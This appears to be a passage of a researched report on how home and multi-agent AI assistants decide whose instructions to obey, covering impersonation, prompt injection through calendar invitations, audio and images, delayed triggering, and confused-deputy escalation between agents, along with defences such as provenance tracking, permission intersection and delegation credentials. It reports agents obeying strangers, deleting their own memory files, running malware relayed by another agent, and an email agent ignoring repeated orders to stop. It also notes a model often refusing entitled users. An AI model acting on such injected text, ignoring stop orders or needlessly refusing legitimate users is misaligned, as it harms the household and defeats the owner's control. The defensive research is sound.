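| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected private information almost perfectly, but it also often refused people who were entitled to access. In a house, an assistant like that would keep a guest out but often lock out the teenager who lives there too. Protection also weakened over the course of a conversation, with Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. In a separate task, the model had to decide whose instructions to follow and then carry them out. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when users' requests agreed to 86.8% when they conflicted.

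These tests concerned information, not devices, and they attached the right name to every request, an advantage that an assistant in a house doesn't have. The scores therefore measure only the errors that remain after something else has correctly identified the speaker.

*Homebot* (2026), a home assistant with a voice interface, tries to provide that identification. It can compare a voice with samples from household members and label the request with the best match, or with "guest" if no match is close enough. This adds the identity missing from the user marker. But if the label only goes into the context, the model still has to weigh it against everything else there, including a guest's claim that the owner has agreed.

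### A caller who says he is the landlord

A man presses the doorbell and tells the assistant through the intercom that he is the landlord and has come about a leak. The assistant replies that it cannot verify this, so he suggests it ask him something only the landlord would know. It asks where the boiler is and what colour the kitchen tiles are. He answers confidently, and it welcomes him.

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, staged a similar exchange with five assistants, in which a user claimed to be one of the model's developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each assistant to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from anyone else. Claude declined, saying it could not check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but said good answers could show knowledge but not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote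 questions, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers came from public information and general engineering knowledge.

The check is circular because the assistant sets the question, has no independent record of the right answer, and grades the reply on how convincing it sounds. The man at the door could have learned about the tiles from an old property listing.

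Abbas and Xu found no sign that the accepted identity brought new powers. Qwen and Mistral replied that it did not change access, and Llama kept refusing requests for secrets such as passwords to other systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study gave the assistants no privileged tool to misuse, and a model's description of its permissions is not a test of them. The study also reports only one outcome per assistant, so it cannot show how often each would be fooled.

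Forged evidence can take the place of a quiz. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) gave impersonators fake images, videos and apps to support their stories. In a case similar to the landlord's, GPT-5.6 Sol paid a small elevator-maintenance fee after seeing a forged inspection report and a fake property-service app, though it later refused to hand over an identity number. In a family-travel scenario, the same model paid 2,400 simulated dollars without calling the concierge, who could have checked the booking. In a less elaborate version of that scenario, Qwen 3.8 Flash phoned the real spouse, heard that the request was false and paid nothing. The call worked because the impersonator had supplied neither the number nor the person who answered.

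The owner's table has no column for landlords, so proof that the man owns the building would establish who he is but would not give him any right to have the door opened. An assistant that concludes he may come in because he is the landlord has made a decision that belongs to the owner.

### When strangers gave the orders

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues give the fullest record of agents obeying people other than their owners. They ran six agents with email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, but could use only its instructions and the conversation to tell the owner from anyone else.

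The agents carried out most of the strangers' requests that did not look harmful, including listing and transferring files. A researcher who said the matter was urgent obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but, when asked for the email containing it, sent the whole email with the number included.

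One researcher changed their display name to the owner's. In a channel where the agent was already suspicious, it detected that the account number was still the researcher's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. Ordinary code that compared account numbers would have refused both times. This is a worse version of the household case in which the teenager starts a new conversation to escape earlier refusals, because the new channel also removed the agent's suspicion about who was speaking.

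The agents also resisted many attacks. None of the more than fourteen variations on fake administrator tags worked. Two agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But their reasoning was poor, because they confirmed the owner's identity by asking the account that the email described as stolen. In another case, the two Claude agents received the same request to move a file, and one complied while the other refused.

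Shapira and colleagues do not estimate how often any of this would happen. They did not record every failed attempt, and several people had tried to impersonate the owner before someone succeeded through a private channel. The software was early-stage, and its users had given the agents very broad permissions. The study shows that agents on capable models will sometimes follow destructive orders from strangers, so an agent's own judgment about whom it works for cannot be relied on.

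### Television, overheard talk and words in a picture

Email and chat supply a sender or an account that software could check, but sound in a room does not. *Homebot* listens for its wake word, then transcribes what follows into an ordinary message with access to the same tools as typed text. If a television speaks the wake word and a command, as in the Burger King commercial, the software will label the television's words as the user's. In the message read aloud, the style suggested the owner but the marker indicated another source. Here both indicate the owner, so even a model that read markers perfectly would get it wrong.

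Two voices can also end up in one transcript. If the owner asks for the hall lamp and a guest calls out to unlock the door as well, the model receives both as a single request unless the software separates the speakers.

Some models process the sound itself instead of a transcript, which preserves clues such as distance and tone of voice but also opens another route for prompt injection. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) studies recordings that carry hidden instructions when the user has asked only for something like a transcription. One defence in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) is a standing instruction to ignore conflicting background or overlapping speech and, when instructions compete, to follow the one that seems most coherent and relevant. This rule is sensible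 for handling noise, but it is a bad way to decide who has authority, because a guest beside the microphone will often sound more coherent than an owner shouting from upstairs.

Pictures raise the same difficulty. A camera image enters the context as one block, and any writing in it gets that block's marker, whether it is a note held up to the doorbell or a subtitle on a television in view of the indoor camera. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher uploaded a picture of a corkboard with instructions addressed to any chatbot that read it. The agent read the instructions and declined to follow them. They were easy to recognise because they included an open command to disregard its other commands. A note taped to the front door with a request to put parcels in the hall would look like something the owner had written, and the agent would have to unlock the door to follow it.

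## How can text the assistant reads now cause a device action later?

The context includes the conversation so far, so a sentence that entered on the first turn is still there on the fifth unless something has removed it. The outside sender's message about opening the door at six can therefore lead the assistant to open it long after the assistant has read the message aloud and the owner has moved on to the shopping list.

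Text can also outlast the conversation, as when the assistant saves a stranger's message as a reminder. Some assistants keep such notes in a long-term memory that the software uses in later conversations, so a note about opening the door at six could reappear next month without the original message. The assistant could instead schedule a task in the home's automation software. Ordinary code would then unlock the door at six with no model involved, even if someone had deleted the conversation beforehand. When a conversation grows too long for the model to accept, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which may repeat the stranger's request in the assistant's own words and omit that a stranger made it.

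### A check that comes too early

Suppose a check blocks device actions on any turn in which the assistant reads text from outside the household. Let U_t be the outside text it reads on turn t. The check blocks a device action on turn t if

U_t ≠ ∅.

On the first turn, the owner asks for the day's messages. U₁ contains the sender's message, but the assistant only reads it aloud, so the check has no action to block. On the fourth turn, the owner makes an ordinary remark, and the model, with the message still in its context, unlocks the door. The assistant has read nothing new on that turn, so U₄ is empty and the check allows the action.

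To catch this, the check has to consider all the outside text that can still influence the model:

U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U_t ≠ ∅.

This version keeps the door shut, but after a single harmless message about parking it also blocks the lamp and the thermostat for the rest of the conversation.

Attackers can exploit the gap with delayed triggering, in which they write text instructing the model to do nothing at first and act on a later turn. The delay misleads people as well as software, because the device moves just after the owner has said something unrelated.

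### An invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used delayed triggering to operate devices in a real apartment. They targeted three assistants that ran on Google's Gemini models: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts.

In their threat model, the attacker knows the victim's email address and can send an email, calendar invitation or shared document. The attacker needs an ordinary laptop but no machine learning expertise. The victim only has to ask the assistant an everyday question, such as what is on the calendar this week. An invitation from a stranger may not appear there, since Google lets people restrict the calendar to known senders or to invitations they have answered. The researchers assume that most people keep a permissive setting, but they did not measure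 how many do. They point out that some likely attackers, such as a former friend or a colleague, are already known senders.

Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, planned the work and passed jobs to specialised agents for services such as Google Calendar and Google Home. Google kept each specialised agent's context separate and did not let one start another. But the calendar agent had to return its results to the orchestrator, and these included the title of the invitation, where the attacker had planted text. The text deferred the action until the user sent an ordinary reply. When the user replied, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which opened the windows. The attacker used other invitations to switch on the boiler and the lights. Both of Google's restrictions held, but they did not prevent the attack because the orchestrator was allowed to start any agent.

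Nassi and colleagues sort their attacks into five classes. Short-term context poisoning affects one conversation and is the entry point for all the others. Long-term memory poisoning changes what the assistant has saved about the user. In tool misuse, the agent that read the planted text misuses its own tools, for instance by deleting calendar events. Automatic agent invocation triggers a different agent, as in the windows attack, and automatic app invocation opens another application on an Android phone. The table lists all 14 scenarios with the researchers' risk ratings before and after their proposed defences.

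| Outcome | Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech from the assistant | Short-term context | High | Low |
| Spam | Short-term context | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing | Short-term context | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation | Long-term memory | Low | Very low |
| Calendar events deleted or added | Tool misuse | Medium | Very low |
| Windows opened | Agent invocation | Critical | Medium |
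| Boiler switched on | Agent invocation | High | Low |
| Lights switched on or off | Agent invocation | High | Low |
| File downloaded to the phone | App invocation | Medium | Very low |
| User's location found | App invocation | High | Low |
| User filmed through Zoom | App invocation | Critical | Medium |
| Meeting details stolen | App invocation | Very high | Medium |
| Emails stolen | App invocation | Critical | Medium |
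| Self-spreading worm | App invocation | Critical | Medium |

Three of the 14 scenarios have weaker evidence than the rest. Phishing and the worm are extrapolated from other demonstrations, and memory poisoning relies on earlier work by Johann Rehberger, who planted false information in Gemini's saved memory. The memory poisoning scenario has a low rating because it leads only to disinformation. A false memory about when to unlock the front door would deserve a much higher rating, although none of the scenarios tests a device action that starts from memory or a scheduled task.

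Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from a security standard for cars. A threat's impact is the worst of its four scores for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Opening the windows is rated "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and "critical" for privacy, because somebody could photograph the resident. The overall rating of critical therefore depends on the photographs, though many households would worry more about the burglar. The researchers report that 73% of the threats are rated high or worse, but in their own list it is ten of 14, or 71%.

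Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The "after" column assumes a set of defences that includes stricter separation between agents and a confirmation whenever outside data plays a part in an action. Nobody attacked a system with those defences. The researchers judged that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, months of preparation and detailed knowledge of the defences, which gives

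(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17.

The improvement on paper is fragile because the category "unlikely" ends at 1.2. If any one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, which would make the attack "moderately likely" and return the rating for the windows from medium to high.

One proposed defence against delayed attacks simulates the same session without the outside text before the assistant acts. If the outcome differs, the software asks the user. Without the invitation, an ordinary reply would not open a window, so the comparison would expose the attack however long ago the assistant had read the invitation. The software would also ask when the user wanted the outside text to affect the device, such as when the oven should follow a recipe.

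The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google replied that it had sped up work on several defences: confirmations for sensitive operations (including device control), stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers meant to detect injected instructions. It said it had confirmed the defences internally by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them. The paper includes no retest by anyone outside Google, and confirmations help only if users understand what they are approving.

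### When a summary drops the owner's rule

The same mechanisms can weaken a limit when nobody is attacking. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In a post that Willison reproduces on his weblog, she explains that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces older context with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent started clearing out old email and ignored at least three orders to stop within about three minutes, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

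Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. The compaction explanation is Yue's own, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed all the instructions to be proactive that she could find and might have missed something.

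This is plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b, a simulated mailbox and the same kind of instruction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted email in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in about 8% of those sessions and 37% of the 75 where the instruction was lost.

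Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so something besides the missing rule must have contributed. The summary may have played a part, since in a published example it changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail. The agent may also have taken the message to continue, which arrived only after compaction, as approval.

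Household rules seem especially easy to lose when a conversation is compacted. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, compacted the conversation, and then asked for something the rule forbade. All tool calls were simulated. No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as destroying a live database. A household rule such as "Guests may not open the front door" is more like the spending limit, because models don't generally refuse to open doors.

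The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was stored. In a smaller test with three models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the developer's instructions, which the software always preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was a user's earlier instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. If an owner tells the assistant in conversation not to let guests unlock the door, the rule is therefore stored in one of the least durable places.

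The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. Outside text can also exploit the summarising step by presenting a rule as not worth keeping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely withstood one fixed version of this attack but broke the rules in 65% of cases when Chen searched for a version that worked against it. Each percentage comes from a small number of runs, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

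Studies differ on how often summaries lose rules in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues inserted single constraints into long histories, and the summarising methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that the next summary kept 81% of 269 constraints in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The most likely reason for the difference is that the inserted constraints sat at the start of about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated material, whereas the programmers' constraints were about the task they were working on. A household assistant that has gone from lamps to recipes to messages probably falls between these two cases.

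Summaries lost 36.8% of the statements about what to leave alone but 6.2% of those about what to build, a difference that matters more for safety than the 81% average. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarising model keeps the information it needs to continue the task, and that it loses more prohibitions because they are needed only to do the task correctly. In a separate test on programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, since each summary started from the one before. The models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

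The agents in that test could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the context. Similarly, a home assistant can ask the device service whether the oven is on, but not what the owner said about the oven last week. Compaction does not explain every failure in the study, however, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

A simple remedy is to keep the rules out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraint into a separate list, and add the list after the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints. Chen put the rules back word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in the main tests. But a forged notice in the recent conversation, claiming that the operator had changed the policy, raised violations to 17%,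 or to 10% when the software marked the rules as impossible to override from the conversation. As with the supposed landlord, the assistant had only text by which to judge a claim of authority. A list built from every user message has a related weakness in a shared house, because it would record a guest's rules as well as the owner's.

### Keeping the text together with its source

Restoring the owner's rules does not remove a stranger's text from the context. SEAgent, a permission system by Ji and colleagues, tracks such text with a graph of where information came from and where it went, and checks each tool call against it. Its designers had to decide what to do with the context and the graph when a request is finished, and each obvious choice has a drawback.

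Suppose the owner looks up a recipe on the web and then asks the assistant to turn on the hall lamp. If the software keeps both the context and the graph, the graph links the web page to the lamp, and the check may raise a false alarm about the unrelated request. If it keeps the context but clears the graph, the model can still read an instruction on the web page to act at the next request, but the software no longer has a record that the instruction came from the web. Delayed triggering exploits this gap. Clearing both avoids the two errors, but then the owner cannot ask for the oven to be set to the temperature in that recipe.

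Ji and colleagues clear both and keep a separate store of past entries. Each entry is a triple

(k, c, v),

where k is its number, c its exact content and v its source: a user, a tool or a database. The source works as a provenance label, a tag that records where a piece of data came from and stays with it. The software adds every user request and every tool result to the store and never rewrites an entry. When a new request q arrives, a second model looks through the store D and returns only the numbers of the entries it considers relevant:

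K = Φ(q, D).

The software copies those entries word for word into a fresh context and, in the graph, links each entry's source to the assistant. The recipe is therefore retrieved along with the record that it came from the web. If the page also contained an instruction to unlock the door, the check would detect a path from the web to the lock. The request for the lamp doesn't retrieve the recipe, so the check doesn't flag it. Because the selecting model returns only numbers, it cannot make a stranger's request look like the owner's preference, as a summary can.

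Ji and colleagues argue formally that this memory opens no new route for an attacker, because any harmful entry must have arrived as a user's request, a tool result or a database result, all of which the system already monitors. The argument is convincing for entries the selecting model retrieves, but less so for those it leaves out. If the owner said this morning that the door must stay locked until she is home, and the model does not select that entry, her instruction is missing, as Yue's was. The store also excludes the assistant's own replies, so a request such as "do what you just suggested" may have nothing to refer to.

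The researchers measured the loss in performance on API-Bank, a set of tasks in which an agent must call the right tools with the right arguments. The table shows the share of correct calls.

| Tools needed | Unprotected agent | SEAgent with memory |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| Two | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Three or more | 66.67% | 77.78% |
| Average | 72.97% | 68.29% |

Ji and colleagues fairly call the difference in the averages modest, but the 24-point drop on two-tool tasks is large. "Find out when my parents arrive and have the heating on by then" is an ordinary request that needs two tools. Ji and colleagues do not explain the drop. SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent on tasks with three or more tools, which suggests that the cause is not the selecting model omitting something the second tool needs, since that should have hurt those tasks too.

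The memory also raised the average time on one-tool tasks from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds, a long wait for a lamp to respond, and increased token use by about a third. In a longer travel-planning test with several agents, however, SEAgent used fewer tokens than the unprotected system, about 3,200 per task against 4,700, because it did not carry the whole history forward, though the simulated users had to send slightly more messages.

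The design escapes the dilemma only if it rarely raises false alarms while the memory is in use. The researchers report false alarm rates from 0% to about 5%, depending on the number of tools, but they measured these with the memory switched off and each conversation condensed into a single request. They left out false alarms with the memory on because the benchmark's earlier turns could already have triggered a rule. Earlier turns are also what would cause a false alarm for an owner who has just read a recipe and now wants to use the lamp.

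## What happens when one agent passes a request to another?

Many assistants consist of several agents that divide the work and send each other requests in ordinary language. Giving each agent only the tools for its own job does not by itself enforce least privilege, because an agent that lacks a tool can ask one that has it. The windows attack exploited this, since the agent that read the invitation could not operate any devices itself.

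### The search agent and the lock agent

Ji and colleagues built a case of this kind around a front door. A user installs a web browsing application from a third-party repository, and it comes with a search agent whose only tool is a web search. The system already includes a lock agent with a tool that unlocks the front door. The search agent's author has given it built-in instructions, which the user can't see, to get the door unlocked before it searches for anything.

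When the user asks for a search, the search agent sends every agent in the system a request to unlock the door. The lock agent then calls its tool. The call succeeds because the lock agent has permission to open the door, and no part of the system checks whether the search agent has it too. This is a confused deputy problem in which the search agent is the outsider and the lock agent is the deputy. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the failure depends on the receiving agent treating the request as authorized.

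Ji and colleagues found that an attacker could make a benign search agent do the same thing by planting instructions in the content it retrieved. This should worry a household more than a malicious agent, because refusing to install unknown applications does not block instructions from a web page.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the attack on AIOS-AutoGen, where agents broadcast messages to each other, and then on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents send messages individually. They call the weakness pervasive, but three frameworks are limited evidence for that claim. They ran case studies and reported no success rate because no large benchmark for such attacks existed. Their system, SEAgent, stops the attack with a rule that blocks sensitive tool calls traceable to an unverified agent.

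### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* with 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried to make each model install and run malware on a test computer in three ways. In the first, a person sent the instructions directly. In the second, the agent found them hidden in a document while answering an ordinary question. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to another agent, which had command-line access to the computer.

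They used six versions of the malicious prompt on each route and ran each version up to three times. The last column below shows how many combinations of model and prompt succeeded.

| Source of the request | Models that ran the malware at least once | Successful combinations, out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 17 of 18 | About 80 (74%) |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 | About 63 (58%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | About 88 (81%) |

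Lupinacci and colleagues emphasise that every model obeyed another agent, but every model except Llama 4 also obeyed a person. A model counted as vulnerable if even one of up to eighteen runs succeeded. Counting combinations is more informative, and the difference by that measure is about seven percentage points.

That difference came from the four models that had most often refused a person: Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. Together they obeyed a person in about 6 of 24 combinations and another agent in about 18. The other fourteen models obeyed another agent slightly less often than they obeyed a person. Any group picked for rarely obeying a person would be likely to show some rise, but a threefold rise is probably too large for selection alone to explain.

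Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents, but their design allows other explanations. In the person's message and the document, urgent, manipulative wording surrounded the command, whereas the first agent passed on the command alone. The second agent's instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The models may therefore have obeyed because the suspicious wording was gone, or because they had been told to expect such requests. A better test would be to send the same bare command from a person and from an agent, keeping the receiving model's instructions the same.

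The reason makes little difference to the household. By the time the outside sender's message reaches the lock agent, it may be just a plain request to unlock the front door, with nothing suspicious left in it.

The researchers also retested three of the models with narrower tools. When the second agent could only run a network test on a given address, it extracted the address and ignored the rest, so the attack through another agent failed on all three models. The other two routes still worked. When the tool was a file-search program that could also run other commands, the attack through another agent succeeded again on all three. A narrow tool helps only if it can't perform the harmful action, but a lock agent's tool is meant to unlock the door.

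### Permission as an intersection

Siu and colleagues locate the confused deputy's mistake in using its own permissions when it should be acting with the user's. The same idea extends to a chain of agents. A delegated action should go ahead only if the user who started the chain, each agent that passed the request on and the agent that finally acts all have permission for it. If P(x) is the set of actions that x may perform, the permitted set is

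P(user) ∩ P(agent₁) ∩ … ∩ P(agentₙ).

Suppose the house has a general assistant, a search agent and a lock agent. Leaving out the smoke alarm and the conditions in the owner's table, their permissions might be:

- P(owner) = {search, lamp, thermostat, camera, oven, door}
- P(guest) = {search, lamp, thermostat}
- P(assistant) = {search, lamp, thermostat, oven, door}
- P(search agent) = {search}
- P(lock agent) = {door}

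In Ji and colleagues' case, the owner asks for a search and the search agent asks for the door. The calculation is

P(owner) ∩ P(search agent) ∩ P(lock agent) = ∅,

because the search agent and the lock agent have no permitted action in common. The door stays shut although the owner and the lock agent may both open it, and the result is the same whether the search agent is malicious or has read a malicious page.

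| Chain | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Owner → assistant → lock agent | {door} |
| Guest → assistant → lock agent | ∅ |
| Guest, with the owner's approval for this request → assistant → lock agent | {door} |
| Owner → search agent → lock agent | ∅ |

Adding another agent to the chain can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a variant of the attack in which an agent without permission launches a new agent that has it. Taking the intersection of the agents' permissions also prevents this, provided the software keeps the launching agent in the chain.

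Ranges work the same way. If the teenager may set the thermostat between 17 and 21 °C and an energy-saving agent may set it between 15 and 19 °C, the teenager can set it only between 17 and 19 °C through that agent.

The calculation works only if the software identifies the user correctly. If the guest picks up the owner's tablet, the software starts from P(owner) and the door opens. The rule also blocks some legitimate requests, since people often delegate a task because they can't do it themselves. An owner might want the search agent to find a recipe and have an oven agent preheat the oven, but the rule prevents this because {search} ∩ {oven} is empty. The owner could give the search agent limited permission to preheat, or the search agent could return the recipe to the assistant, which would then ask the oven agent to preheat the oven.

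### Carrying the limit from one service to another

A program with access to the whole chain can calculate the intersection easily. But if different companies run the search service and the lock service, neither can look up the owner's table. A delegation credential solves this by carrying the limit with the request. It is a signed record of which actions the holder may take, on whose behalf, and until when.

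Say the owner asks the assistant to open the door at ten to six. The home's software gives the assistant a ten-minute credential for the devices the owner may use. Before contacting the lock agent, the assistant restricts the credential to the front door and to a single unlocking. The lock service checks the credential's signature and restrictions before it moves the bolt.

Macaroons, a credential format from 2014, make such restrictions hard to remove. They use a function called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The issuer starts with a secret key k and an identifier, and each restriction c_i then produces a new code from the previous one:

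s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier), s_i = HMAC(s_{i−1}, c_i).

The assistant passes on the restrictions and only the last code. The lock agent can't remove the last restriction because that would require the previous code, which it can't work out from the one it has. It can add a restriction of its own, and *CAPMAS* (2026) notes that a holder can do this without contacting the issuer. A service that knows k can recompute the codes to check that nobody has altered the list.

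*AgentCap* (2026) uses a separate signature from each agent. Its check works backwards from the last agent to the original grant, confirming at each step that the signature is valid, the permissions have only narrowed, and nobody has revoked the credential. It doesn't rely on earlier checks. The system also limits which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long a chain may grow, so a household could forbid search agents from delegating to lock agents.

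Credential expiry matters because agents can outlive the task they were created for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone has shut down their supervisor. An orphaned lock agent with a ten-minute credential can't open the door once that credential expires.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a working design that combines narrowing, short lifetimes and revocation, and also ties each credential to the program that received it. Someone who steals a copy can't use it from elsewhere unless they can also pass as that program. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over one agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could reach all 8,100 when each agent passed on its credential unchanged, but an average of 1.5 when credentials were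 narrowed. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

These figures come from a company that sells agent security software, and the tests didn't use a language model. The reduction to 1.5 actions follows almost directly from the design, which permits only the actions in the delegated task. The tests confirm that the code enforces a narrow grant, but they don't examine whether anyone would choose the right grant.

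That choice is difficult. If the assistant gives the search agent the owner's credential without narrowing it, the search agent can have the door opened, and every signature will still be valid. *CAPMAS* acknowledges that macaroons provide no way to determine which permissions a request in ordinary language warrants, and it adds a step that derives them from the user's words. "Get the house ready for my parents" is as ambiguous for that step as it was for the definition of T_q.

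Signatures also depend on the signing key staying secret. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) combines signed credentials with an independently derived policy and a restricted environment for running actions. Its tests include an attacker who has the signing key.

### How far current protocols support this

Most of the controls for safe delegation are older than language model agents, but common agent software doesn't combine them. Dantuluri and Sundi checked three popular frameworks and one protocol against eight requirements, including a traceable chain of delegation, permissions that only narrow, credentials tied to their holder, short lifetimes and enforcement outside the model. The three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight by default. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph but only inspected the code of the other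 two. Developers can add these controls to all three frameworks, none of which is presented as an authorisation system.

The protocol was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, which Home Assistant uses for outside apps. Its authorisation rules of July 2026 build on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. They support short-lived credentials and tie each one to a particular server, so a credential for the recipe service won't work on the lock service. But they don't require permissions to narrow when one agent delegates to another, and they don't record the chain of delegation. The lock service could confirm that a credential was meant for it and still have no record that a search agent had started the request.

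Token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, can record on whose behalf each party is acting, and macaroons can narrow permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that specifies how to combine these features with short-lived credentials tied to their holder and enforcement outside the model each time an agent delegates. This assessment rests on their own reading of the specifications. Their two tables on MCP give different ratings for revocation, key replacement and audit records, though both rate narrowing as absent.

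Deployments can fall short even of what MCP offers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. A household that connects its lock through such a server would have trouble establishing who sent a request, let alone who had delegated it.

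### A permitted request made for a bad reason

Intersecting permissions covers only the parties that pass on a request, but other parties can influence the request. If the search agent returns a recipe and the assistant then asks to use the oven, the search agent is no longer in the chain, although its text determines what the oven does. In the windows attack, the calendar agent influenced the request in the same way from outside the chain. The user, the orchestrator and the Google Home agent all had permission to open the windows, so intersecting their permissions would have allowed the attack.

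*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in an office. A user asks for a summary of invoices, and an email among them requests a payment. The main agent passes this request to a finance agent but leaves out the task's read-only limit, and the payment service receives a valid credential. The service can identify the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call. A credential that preserved the read-only limit would have stopped the payment.

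A narrow credential does not help when an attacker triggers an action the user has already authorised. Suppose the owner expects a parcel and asks the search agent to watch the delivery company's page and have the door unlocked when the courier arrives. The owner allows it to request one unlocking between two and six. At three, a fake delivery page reports that the courier is outside, and the search agent asks the lock agent to open the door. The owner has the authority to open the door, and both agents are acting within their permissions. The credential is genuine, narrow and still in date, so the lock service opens the door. A record of the chain would show the owner which agent had asked, but only after the door had opened.

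## Does training the model or screening its input stop escalation?

The fake delivery page gets the door open because every participant in the chain has permission to open it. To stop the request, the model or another program has to recognize that the page is suspect. Developers can train the model to resist instructions from text that has no authority. They can also add a classifier, a separate program that labels text as, for example, "attack" or "harmless". Both measures reduce escalation considerably, but neither eliminates it, and neither can tell a guest from the owner unless other software identifies the speaker.

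### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI published a training method called the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in tool results. Training examples teach it to follow lower-ranked text that is compatible with higher-ranked text, and to answer as if it had never seen lower-ranked text that conflicts.

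The method assumes that the application puts each text in the right block and that the ranks match people's real authority. The second assumption fails in a shared house, where the owner and an overnight guest both rank as users. A developer can write the owner's table into the top-ranked instructions, but the model can apply it only if it can identify the speaker. Training can also teach the wrong cues. Wang and colleagues' models learned to recognise certain tasks and phrases instead of the role markers.

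SecAlign, another training method, concentrates on the boundary between an instruction the application trusts and the data the model is supposed to work on. Each training input x contains a trusted instruction and some data with a planted instruction inside. The developer supplies two answers: y⁺, which follows the trusted instruction, and y⁻, which follows the planted one. Training then increases the margin

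m = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The margin starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻. This is called preference training. Ordinary training on good answers would show the model only y⁺, whereas here it also learns to avoid y⁻.

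SecAlign assumes that the application puts only trusted text in the instruction part of the input, puts everything else in the data part, and removes anything in the data that imitates the markers between the two parts.

### A guest's words in the owner's instruction

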